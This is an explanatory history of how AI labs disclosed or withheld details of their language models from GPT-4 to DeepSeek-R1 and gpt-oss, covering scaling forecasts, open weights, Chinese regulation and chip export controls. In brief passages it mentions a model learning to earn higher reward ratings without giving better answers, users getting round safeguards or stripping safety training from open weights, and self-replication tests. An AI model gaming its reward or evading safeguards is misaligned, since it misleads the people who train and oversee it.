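OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long and devotes one short paragraph, near the beginning, to how the firm built the model. According to the report, OpenAI trained GPT-4, a transformer, to predict the next token, using public data and data licensed from other companies, and then refined it with RLHF. OpenAI gave no further details, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The table compares the report with Brown and colleagues' paper on GPT-3.

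| Item | GPT-3 paper, 2020 | GPT-4 report, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, plus the sizes of seven smaller versions | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, with 96 attention heads | "Transformer-style" |
| Training data | Five datasets, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data, mostly from before September 2021 |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
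| Training compute | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster, number not given | Withheld |
| Training settings | Batch size and learning rate for every version | Withheld |
| Overlap between training data and tests | Figures for each test | Figures for each test |
| Risks | Experiments on whether people could recognise machine-written news, among others | Safety scores, tests by outside experts and a long appendix on risks |

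OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 was larger than the model behind ChatGPT, but did not say how much larger. The magazine's article *GPT-4 is bigger and better than ChatGPT* (2023) called GPT-4 the company's most secretive release so far.

One chapter shows how carefully OpenAI separated its results from its recipe. Before spending a fortune on a training run, a developer wants to know how good the model will be. OpenAI trained much smaller models in the same way and fitted a curve to their losses:

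L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, c is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used, and a and b describe how quickly the rest of the loss falls as compute increases. None of the small models used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, yet the curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI made the prediction soon after the main run began, without using any partial results. OpenAI also predicted how many Python programming problems GPT-4 would solve, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. That forecast was less consistently accurate, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group of problems.

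A competitor could learn from this that such forecasts work, which is useful to know. But OpenAI did not publish the values of a, b and c, and it drew its charts on a scale where GPT-4's compute equals 1. A year earlier, Hoffmann and colleagues had published every number in their formula for Chinchilla, so anyone could use it to plan a model.

### Competition and safety as reasons

The report gives competition and safety equal weight, but Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, emphasized competition. An hour after the announcement, he declined to tell MIT Technology Review why GPT-4 was better, because "it's pretty competitive out there". He told Fortune that the main reason for the secrecy was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to copy its work quickly (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*).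 He said safety would become important later, once models could easily do serious harm.

Sutskever was just as direct in an interview with The Verge, published in Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason" for withholding methods "as the competitive side". This is strong evidence about OpenAI's motives in March 2023, because safety was the more flattering explanation and Sutskever could easily have put it first.

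When Vincent asked why OpenAI had abandoned the openness it promised at its founding in 2015, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that if AI was going to become extremely powerful, it made no sense to give it away. This argument applies most clearly to weights, which OpenAI had not released for a leading language model since GPT-2. Parameter counts and data mixtures are less dangerous to disclose, because only an organisation with a huge budget for chips could use them to build another GPT-4.

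The two reasons can also support each other. That week Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that other developers would not impose some of the safety limits that OpenAI did (Fortune, 2023). If he was right, helping competitors catch up would also make AI less safe. This argument suits whichever firm is ahead, but it could still be correct.

Some observers also suspected a legal motive, since text collected from the web probably includes copyrighted work and several makers of image generators were already facing lawsuits. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI regarded training data as technology and kept it private for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in its training data.

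OpenAI also had feedback from ChatGPT's users, which a rival would have lacked even with a full description of OpenAI's methods. Ryan Lowe, who helped lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions, told Kahn that this feedback had helped to refine GPT-4.

### What OpenAI did disclose

Most of the report is about GPT-4's abilities and faults. The model scored 86.4% on MMLU, about 17 points more than PaLM. It scored in the top 10% on a simulated American bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10%. OpenAI also published poor results, such as a rating below the fifth percentile in competitive programming.

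For the safety tests, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, to try to make GPT-4 produce harmful output. It reported that GPT-4 complied with forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and produced toxic text in 0.73% of cases on a standard test, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. It admitted that determined users could still get round the safeguards. It also found that GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right before RLHF, but much less closely afterwards.

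OpenAI disclosed more about its safety methods than about the rest of its training process. For example, it explained how it used GPT-4 to grade the model's own replies during training. The grader used written criteria to classify each reply as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a harmless answer. The grade served as a reward, so the model learned to refuse dangerous requests without refusing innocent ones. OpenAI lost little by sharing this method, and the public would benefit if competitors copied it.

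A later review, *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), credits GPT-4 with setting a precedent for presenting benchmark results, safety findings and limitations together, and argues that this influenced the wider industry. Technical reports did become more useful for deciding whether to use a model, but they explained less about how it worked.

### Objections from researchers

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told MIT Technology Review that OpenAI had become "a fully closed company with scientific communication akin to press releases for products". He added that it was hard to judge how impressive the results were without technical details. *GPT-4 is here* (2023), published in *Nature*, also reported frustration among scientists over the secrecy.

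Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI was most concerned about the training data. Schmidt told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to predict where it will fail, and that nobody should trust a self-driving car that has never trained in snow. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, accepted that OpenAI had every right to protect its business but called the decision a "bad precedent". Falcon argued that ethical researchers could hardly suggest repairs for a model if they did not know how it worked.

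*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), which appeared the same month, said the GPT-4 report lacked almost everything needed to understand the model's architecture. The paper speculated, from the model's behaviour and a few hints, that GPT-4 was something like a mixture-of-experts model. Three years earlier, OpenAI had published GPT-3's design in a table.

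Sutskever conceded that there was "merit" in the view that wider study of models helps make them safer, but said OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access to its systems. Such access lets outsiders test a model's behaviour but not replicate its training, and OpenAI chose who received it. OpenAI also promised in the report to share further details with third parties, who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons were good but objected to companies making such decisions alone, and wanted independent bodies to help judge which models developers should release.

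### PaLM 2, Gemini and Claude

Google followed OpenAI's example within two months, withholding the number of parameters when it announced PaLM 2 in May 2023. *Universal Self-Adaptive Prompting* (2023), a paper on better ways of phrasing requests, used both generations of PaLM. It gave the number of parameters, training tokens and chips for the first, but could describe PaLM 2-M only as a transformer with a certain kind of training objective and better multilingual and reasoning skills. According to *A Reality check of the benefits of LLM in business* (2024), Google did name the kinds of data it had used, including web pages, books, research papers, code and conversations, and reported that it had tested every version for potential harms and biases.

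*Gemini* (2023), Google's December report on its next family of models, revealed more than OpenAI had about GPT-4. Google named its chips and described how it had linked them across several data centres to train Gemini Ultra, the largest version. Chips fail constantly at that scale, so Google kept spare copies of the model in the chips' memory to resume training quickly after a fault. This raised the share of time spent on useful work from 85% to 97%. Google also had to search for chips that made silent calculation errors, which it expected to disrupt training every week or two. Few competitors had a comparable network of chips, so Google could describe these problems without helping many of them.

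It gave exact sizes only for the two smallest models, which run on phones and have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. For the larger ones it published no parameter count, token count or number of chips. It did write that it had chosen the number of tokens for the largest models by the approach of Hoffmann and colleagues. Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, so D = 20N, and for a model that uses all its parameters on every token the formula for training compute becomes:

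C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

Anyone who learned one of the three quantities could then estimate the other two. A developer that wants to hide a model's size therefore has good reason to hide its token count and compute as well.

Google reported that Gemini Ultra beat the previous best result on 30 of 32 benchmarks. It scored 90.04% on MMLU, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the models were tested differently. Google had Gemini Ultra reason through each question many times and took the consensus answer when there was one, whereas GPT-4 answered directly after seeing five examples.

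Google's own experiments also supported the critics who wanted to know more about training data. A hundred extra training steps on web extracts related to HellaSwag, a test of common sense, raised Gemini Ultra's score to 96.0%, above the 92.3% that Google measured for GPT-4. Google acknowledged that benchmark results can depend on what is in the training data. Since neither Google nor OpenAI published its data, outsiders could not check how much this affected the other scores.

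Later Google papers added little about how the models were built. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024), for example, named the type of chip used to train Gemini 1.5 Pro and referred readers to the earlier reports for the rest. The first Gemini report did explain how Google assessed possible harms, set rules for the model's behaviour and tested the model before release.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, announced Claude on the same day as GPT-4. It published no parameter count, token count or training compute for any Claude model through 2024, but it shared some of its methods, including constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Its model card for Claude 3, from March 2024, described the training data in general terms: public web text up to August 2023, data from other companies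 and paid contractors, and text Anthropic had generated itself. The card was more specific about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had tested whether the models could survive and copy themselves without human help, assist with biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and concluded that the models did not yet require the stricter precautions in its safety policy.

In September 2024 OpenAI began to withhold part of a model's output. Its new model, o1, reasons at length before it answers, but users saw only a summary of this reasoning. OpenAI's reasons included user experience, its wish to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and competitive advantage. The full text would have been excellent training material for competitors.

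### The leaders at the end of 2024

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the most capable models at the end of 2024, and all three kept the weights private. OpenAI's o1 led in difficult mathematics and science, and in December the company announced results for a stronger successor, o3, which the public could not yet use. An experimental version of Google's Gemini led the visitor ratings on Chatbot Arena that month, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a favourite among programmers. The strongest models that anyone could download were Meta's Llama family and those from several new Chinese laboratories.

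## 2023 and 2024: Meta's open weights and China's new laboratories

While OpenAI and Google were becoming more secretive, Meta released the weights of a series of models that performed almost as well as theirs. Chinese firms soon did the same, partly by building on what Meta had published. In December 2024 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model that beat Meta's best model on many tests and used less than a tenth of the training compute.

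### LLaMA and its leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta would approve case by case under a noncommercial licence. Meta had offered its largest OPT model, OPT-175B, on similar terms a year earlier, but LLaMA was a much better model.

Meta wanted the smaller versions to be cheap to run, so it trained them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). The smallest was trained on a trillion tokens, about 150 per parameter, and was still improving when training ended. The version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics chip.

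Training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. It was competitive with Chinchilla and PaLM, though a few points behind both on the exam-style test MMLU. Touvron and colleagues suspected that it lagged because they had trained it on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while its rivals used up to 2 terabytes of books. They used only publicly available text and published the share of each source.

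Meta lost control of the weights within about a week. On 3 March someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution called the result the worst of both worlds, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Meta defended its approval system, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would continue its open research.

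Programmers soon had the smallest version running on laptops. Researchers at Stanford University turned it into a chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. They trained it on 52,000 instructions and answers that they had generated with a closed OpenAI model. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

In June two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They argued that Meta should have expected the leak and had apparently not assessed the risks in any meaningful way (US Senate, 2023). They also said that LLaMA would write a message in which the sender pretended to be a relative who needed money, while ChatGPT refused. The comparison was a little unfair, because LLaMA was a raw text predictor and ChatGPT was a finished product with safety training. But users who have a model's weights can also remove its safety training,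 so the senators' broader concern did not depend on the comparison.

### Llama 2 and the 700-million-user threshold

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and dropped its ban on commercial use. Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version. It named Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, as its preferred partner for Llama 2.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* contained two conditions aimed at competitors. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. This condition counted users only in the month before the release, so in practice it affected a few companies that were already huge, and a start-up that passed the threshold later would keep its rights. Under the second condition, nobody could use Llama 2 or its output to improve a different language model.

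In *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print*, Robison (2023) identified Snapchat, TikTok and WeChat as likely targets. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told Robison that a capable free model would make it harder for Google or OpenAI to compete on price. Nathan Lambert, then at Hugging Face, thought Llama 2 was not fully open source but far more open than other leading models of recent years.

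Meta disclosed less about its training data as it loosened the licence. It had named every source for the first LLaMA, but described the Llama 2 data only as a new mix of publicly available online text. Legal risk is a plausible explanation, since one of LLaMA's sources, Books3, contained pirated books, and several authors sued Meta over it in July 2023.

### Llama 3.1 and Meta's business case

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters, all active for every token. Meta chose this design over a mixture-of-experts model because it expected training to be more stable. It trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens with more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost 50 times as much as for the largest Llama 2.

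In Meta's own tests, the 405-billion-parameter model was roughly as good as GPT-4 and close to the best models then available. GPT-4 was 16 months old, so the release lag was still more than a year. Few people could run the model themselves. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up 810 gigabytes, more than the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory in a standard server with eight H100s. Meta also supplied an 8-bit version that fits on such a server.

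The paper is far more detailed than OpenAI's report on GPT-4. It describes the model's layers, the learning rates, how the data was filtered and the mix of data used: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% languages other than English. It does not list sources from which someone could rebuild the dataset.

Meta's *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024) announced that developers could now use the model's output to improve other models. This made it legal to distill Llama, whereas OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competing ones. The user threshold remained in Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* a few months later.

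Zuckerberg explained the strategy in an open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, on the day of the release. He wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed model, and cited his experience of building apps under Apple's rules. If outside developers adopted Llama, he argued, they would also produce tools, efficiency improvements and chips for it that Meta could use. He expected enough competition that Meta would not lose a large lead by giving away any one model. Free weights would undercut the revenue of a firm that sold access to its models, but Meta earned its money elsewhere. He said Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers had standardised on them.

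Zuckerberg also rejected the argument that American firms should keep their weights from China. He thought China was good at espionage and would probably steal closed models anyway, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage the United States and its allies.

The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering explanation, that Meta had come late to the AI race and wanted to disrupt it with a free model. This is compatible with the letter, since a firm that is behind and sells something else can hurt its rivals by giving its model away while losing little itself. It has less reason to do so if it takes the lead or starts selling access. A year later, Nolan's *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (2025) reported that he had become more cautious. In 2026 Meta released closed models.

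Two developers outside the United States, China and Russia also released strong open-weight models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 40B in May 2023 and a 180-billion-parameter version that September. Mistral, a Paris start-up whose three founders included two LLaMA researchers, released a 7-billion-parameter model under a permissive licence in September 2023. Its Mixtral model followed in December and made the mixture-of-experts design popular among open models. In February 2024 Mistral began selling access to a larger model whose weights it did not release.

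### China's rush of new models

Baidu was the first large Chinese company to present a rival to ChatGPT. It showed Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-4. The demonstrations were recorded, and Baidu's shares fell sharply that day. The public got unrestricted access on 31 August. Baidu did not release the model's weights, and its chief executive, Robin Li, argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones.

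Dozens of other companies, universities and institutes announced models in 2023. Li counted 238 in China by October of that year, and complained that there were far too few useful applications for them. The total is a poor measure of China's position at the frontier, since many of these models were small or adapted from existing ones. The table lists the start-ups that mattered most.

| Start-up | Founded | Founders' background | Open-weight language models by the end of 2024 |
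|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu AI | 2019 | Researchers at Tsinghua University | GLM-130B, then the smaller ChatGLM and GLM-4 models |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Yan Junjie, formerly of the image-recognition company SenseTime | None |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Yang Zhilin, who had done research at Google and Meta | None |
| Baichuan | 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search company Sogou | Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters |
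| 01.AI | 2023 | Kai-Fu Lee, former head of Google in China | Yi, with up to 34 billion parameters |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the hedge fund High-Flyer | All its main models |

Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on consumer apps. Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, became popular because it could read very long documents, and MiniMax ran an app for chatting with fictional characters. Most of the others released their weights for free, which was a cheap way for an unknown firm to get programmers' attention.

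Alibaba had its own reason to publish weights, because it rents out computing power and customers who adopt a free model may pay Alibaba to run it. It introduced its Qwen models in April 2023 and released the first weights in August. By September 2024 the Qwen2.5 series came in seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Five of the seven had a permissive licence. The licence for the largest had a user threshold like Meta's, but set at 100 million monthly users.

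### Yi and the Llama architecture

01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, and it quickly ranked near the top of Hugging Face's table of open models. A developer then noticed that Yi had the same architecture as Llama, except that 01.AI had renamed two components. Some critics concluded that China's most promising new model was an American model under another name.

01.AI replied that it had changed the names during experiments and restored the original ones so that software written for Llama would work with Yi. It acknowledged using Llama's architecture but had trained the weights from scratch, on about 3 trillion tokens that it collected and filtered itself. EleutherAI, the volunteer group behind the Pile dataset, defended 01.AI and said that reusing architectures was normal practice.

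The technical evidence favours that defence. An architecture specifies which multiplications happen in what order, and it contains nothing that the model has learned. Llama's own architecture also came mostly from earlier models. Touvron and colleagues credited GPT-3 for the position of one step in each layer, PaLM for another component, and an EleutherAI model for the way LLaMA keeps track of word order. 01.AI still deserves criticism for failing to credit Meta clearly at first. Following Llama could save a new laboratory a lot of work, because it got a design that was known to work at scale and a large supply of compatible software.

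### China's rules for public AI services

Chinese developers needed the state's approval before they could offer a chatbot to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the rules on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August, according to Guarini Global's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and prevent output that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Providers must also use lawfully sourced training data, respect intellectual property and explain their data to inspectors on request.

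A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment, and its provider must register the algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024 set out specific tests for the assessment. Providers should ask a model at least 500 questions it ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95% of them. They should also ask it at least 500 acceptable questions, including ones about Chinese politics and history, and it should refuse no more than 5%. By the end of 2024 the authorities had registered 302 services.

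Meeting these requirements took time and money, as Baidu's five-month wait to open Ernie Bot to everyone shows. But the final rules were milder than the April 2023 draft, which had required generated content to be true and accurate. They call instead for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, and exempt research and development that does not serve the mainland public.

The rules apply to services, including those offered through an API, and contain no provision on publishing a model's weights. Under the exemption, a laboratory could therefore put a model online for researchers and foreign users without first running a registered chatbot. The state also protected domestic firms from competition, since the authorities can block foreign services that break the rules, though OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China anyway.

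### American controls on chips

The other constraint was US export controls. On 7 October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT appeared, the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. A chip needed a licence, which the department would normally refuse, if it reached two thresholds. One was a performance score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each value. The other was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, with a score of 4,992 (312 × 16) and a data exchange speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

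Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections but the same processing power as the A100 and H100. The department closed this loophole on 17 October 2023 by dropping the connection test. It also added lower limits, partly based on performance per unit of chip area, so that firms could not combine many weaker chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 (148 × 16), just below a new threshold of 2,400.

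| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Connection speed (gigabytes per second) | Exports to China under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Barred | Barred |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Barred | Barred |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Barred |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | Allowed | Barred |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Allowed |

The H20 is slow for training, with about 15% of the H100's processing power. It is much better at running a finished model, because a chip has to read the active weights from memory to generate each token, and the H20 reads from memory faster than the H100. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, reported that Nvidia had produced more than a million chips of this kind for China in nine months.

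Chinese firms also kept the chips they had bought before each rule took effect, including about 10,000 A100s acquired by High-Flyer. They could rent barred chips in data centres abroad, because the rules restricted exports but not remote use, and smugglers supplied more. The controls made computing scarcer and more expensive in China, but for about a year they allowed the sale of a chip that was excellent for training, and DeepSeek used that chip to train V3.

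### DeepSeek before V3

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, which used machine learning to trade shares, so it began with chips, engineers and an owner that did not need quick revenue from AI. Its first large model, released in November 2023, had 67 billion parameters and closely followed Llama's design. Liang later said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, 2025).

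DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, differed from Llama in two ways. It was a mixture-of-experts model, with 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters active for each token, and it introduced multi-head latent attention. A transformer normally stores a key and a value for each earlier token in every layer to avoid recomputing them, which takes a lot of memory for long texts. DeepSeek compressed the keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers per token, and reported that they took up 93% less memory than in its previous model.

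The model was so cheap to run that DeepSeek charged about one yuan, or 14 US cents, per million tokens of input. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, cut their prices within weeks, in some cases to zero.

### DeepSeek-V3: training and cost

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. Most layers contain 256 specialised experts, of which a routing component picks eight, plus one expert that every token uses. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, and the usual formula gives the training compute:

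6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B took about 11.5 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3. The two models were trained on almost the same amount of text, so nearly all of the difference comes from the number of active parameters, which is 405 billion for Llama and 37 billion for DeepSeek-V3.

DeepSeek worked around the H800's slow connections in software. The model's experts are on different chips, so tokens constantly move between chips. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit. It also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones and allow about twice as many operations per second.

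The company published the chip time for each stage and priced it at an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Training to follow instructions | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

These figures are consistent with one another, though some commentators doubted them. Main training on a cluster of 2,048 chips would take about 54 days. Dividing the compute by the chip time gives roughly 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. This is about a third of the H800's peak with 16-bit numbers and a sixth of its peak with 8-bit numbers, an ordinary level of efficiency. Epoch AI did a similar calculation and found that the reported chip time was, if anything, high for such a model. *LLM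 Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used its own cost formulas to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported total.

The $5.6 million is what it would have cost to rent the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek said that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the development of the reasoning model R1, whose output helped to refine V3. SemiAnalysis estimated that servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate, and believed that DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Those sums cover more than V3, because DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

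Newspapers often compared the $5.6 million with American companies' total spending on AI, which made the gap look far larger than it was. A fairer comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. V3 needed about an eleventh as many GPU hours, on chips with slower connections. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* also judged V3 extremely good for the compute it used.

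V3 outperformed Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on key benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 solved 90.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 78.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Claude fixed more faults in real software, 50.8% against V3's 42.0%. Anyone, including companies of any size, could download the weights and use them commercially, but the licence banned military and certain harmful uses. V3 lacked the long reasoning that kept OpenAI's o1 ahead on difficult problems.

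## January 2025 to August 2026: Chinese firms take the lead in open weights

DeepSeek published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025, less than four weeks after V3. Like OpenAI's o1, R1 reasons at length before it answers, and it did about as well as o1 on difficult mathematics. Over the next year and a half, Chinese firms released most of the strongest open-weight models. Meta lost its lead with Llama 4, which disappointed many developers in April 2025. In the same period, OpenAI released the weights of a large language model for the first time since GPT-2.

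### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek explained its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from the base version of V3, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding tasks. Nobody showed the model how to solve them. It wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program rewarded those that were correct and properly laid out. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

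A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. The advantage, A, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from similar answers. If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. This procedure is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It uses much less memory than the usual alternative, which needs a second model of similar size to predict how well each answer will score.

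The first result was R1-Zero. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it checked or revised earlier steps more often. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

To make R1 easier to use, DeepSeek started again with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. The language reward slightly lowered the model's scores. DeepSeek then trained the model on writing and general questions, followed by a final round in which reward models rated how helpful and harmless its answers were. It used these ratings in only the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because with more training the model might learn to earn higher ratings without giving better answers.

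This table compares R1 with o1, using the figures DeepSeek published.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Codeforces (share of human programmers beaten) | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 49.2% | 48.9% |

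Most of these differences are too small to matter. AIME 2024 had 30 questions, so R1's lead there amounts to less than a fifth of a question. o1 was clearly better only at science. R1 was not much better than V3 at repairing software, because the tests for such work run slowly and DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on it. OpenAI had shown a preview of o1 in September 2024, so the release lag for this kind of reasoning was about four months, compared with more than a year for GPT-4.

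DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and explicitly let others train models on R1's output. It also released six smaller models, built on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on R1's answers. Unlike o1, R1 showed users its full reasoning. DeepSeek did not publish the training data.

Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all 2025 work on reinforcement learning for language models might have been inspired by R1 "one way or another", according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

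DeepSeek rated the safety of the model on its own as moderate, comparable to GPT-4o, and said that adding its separate risk-control system made the model safer. Anyone who downloads the weights has to build their own risk-control system.

### The market reaction

R1's price attracted as much attention as its scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. Anyone with enough chips could offer R1, so competition would also keep its price close to the cost of running it. DeepSeek later said that R1's reinforcement learning cost about $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million for training V3.

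Investors took about a week to react. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared closing prices on 24 and 27 January. Nvidia fell 17.0% and an index of semiconductor shares fell 9.1%, but the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost only 1.5%. Chip shares probably fell more because investors expected AI companies to buy fewer chips if a strong model needed so little computing. Taboga did not try to isolate the effect of R1, and companies were also reporting earnings that week.

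Taboga found that demand for chips did not decline over the next eighteen months, while people used both open and closed models much more. If investors expected lower demand, they were wrong. Cheaper models seem to have increased the use of AI rather than reduced spending on hardware.

### OpenAI's response

On 31 January 2025, during a Reddit question-and-answer session, a user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would consider releasing weights and publishing more research. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone at the company agreed and it was not the highest priority. He also expected OpenAI to stay ahead, but by less than in previous years.

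At the end of March Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight model. The company postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests, and released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for each token, and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller version has 21 billion parameters and can run on a good laptop. OpenAI reported that the larger one performed almost as well as o4-mini, one of its closed reasoning models. The company did not release the training data.

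OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss for biological and cyber threats to test what would happen if someone retrained the model to do harm. It concluded that even this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

R1 probably influenced OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, given how soon afterwards Altman publicly changed his position. The US government may also have influenced it. In July 2025 it had urged American firms to release open models, and Altman presented gpt-oss as part of an American alternative for developers around the world. But two days after releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, a much stronger model, and kept its weights private. gpt-oss was popular all the same, and in October 2026 the Japanese-language benchmark *J-tau* (2026) still tested it alongside much newer Chinese models.

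### The Chinese releases

Several Chinese firms that had kept their models closed began to release weights in 2025. MiniMax did so a few days before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 cannot have been the only cause. The most striking change was at Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, had argued in 2024 that closed models would stay ahead. In February 2025 he said DeepSeek had taught Baidu that releasing the best models greatly helps adoption. The table lists some of the main releases.

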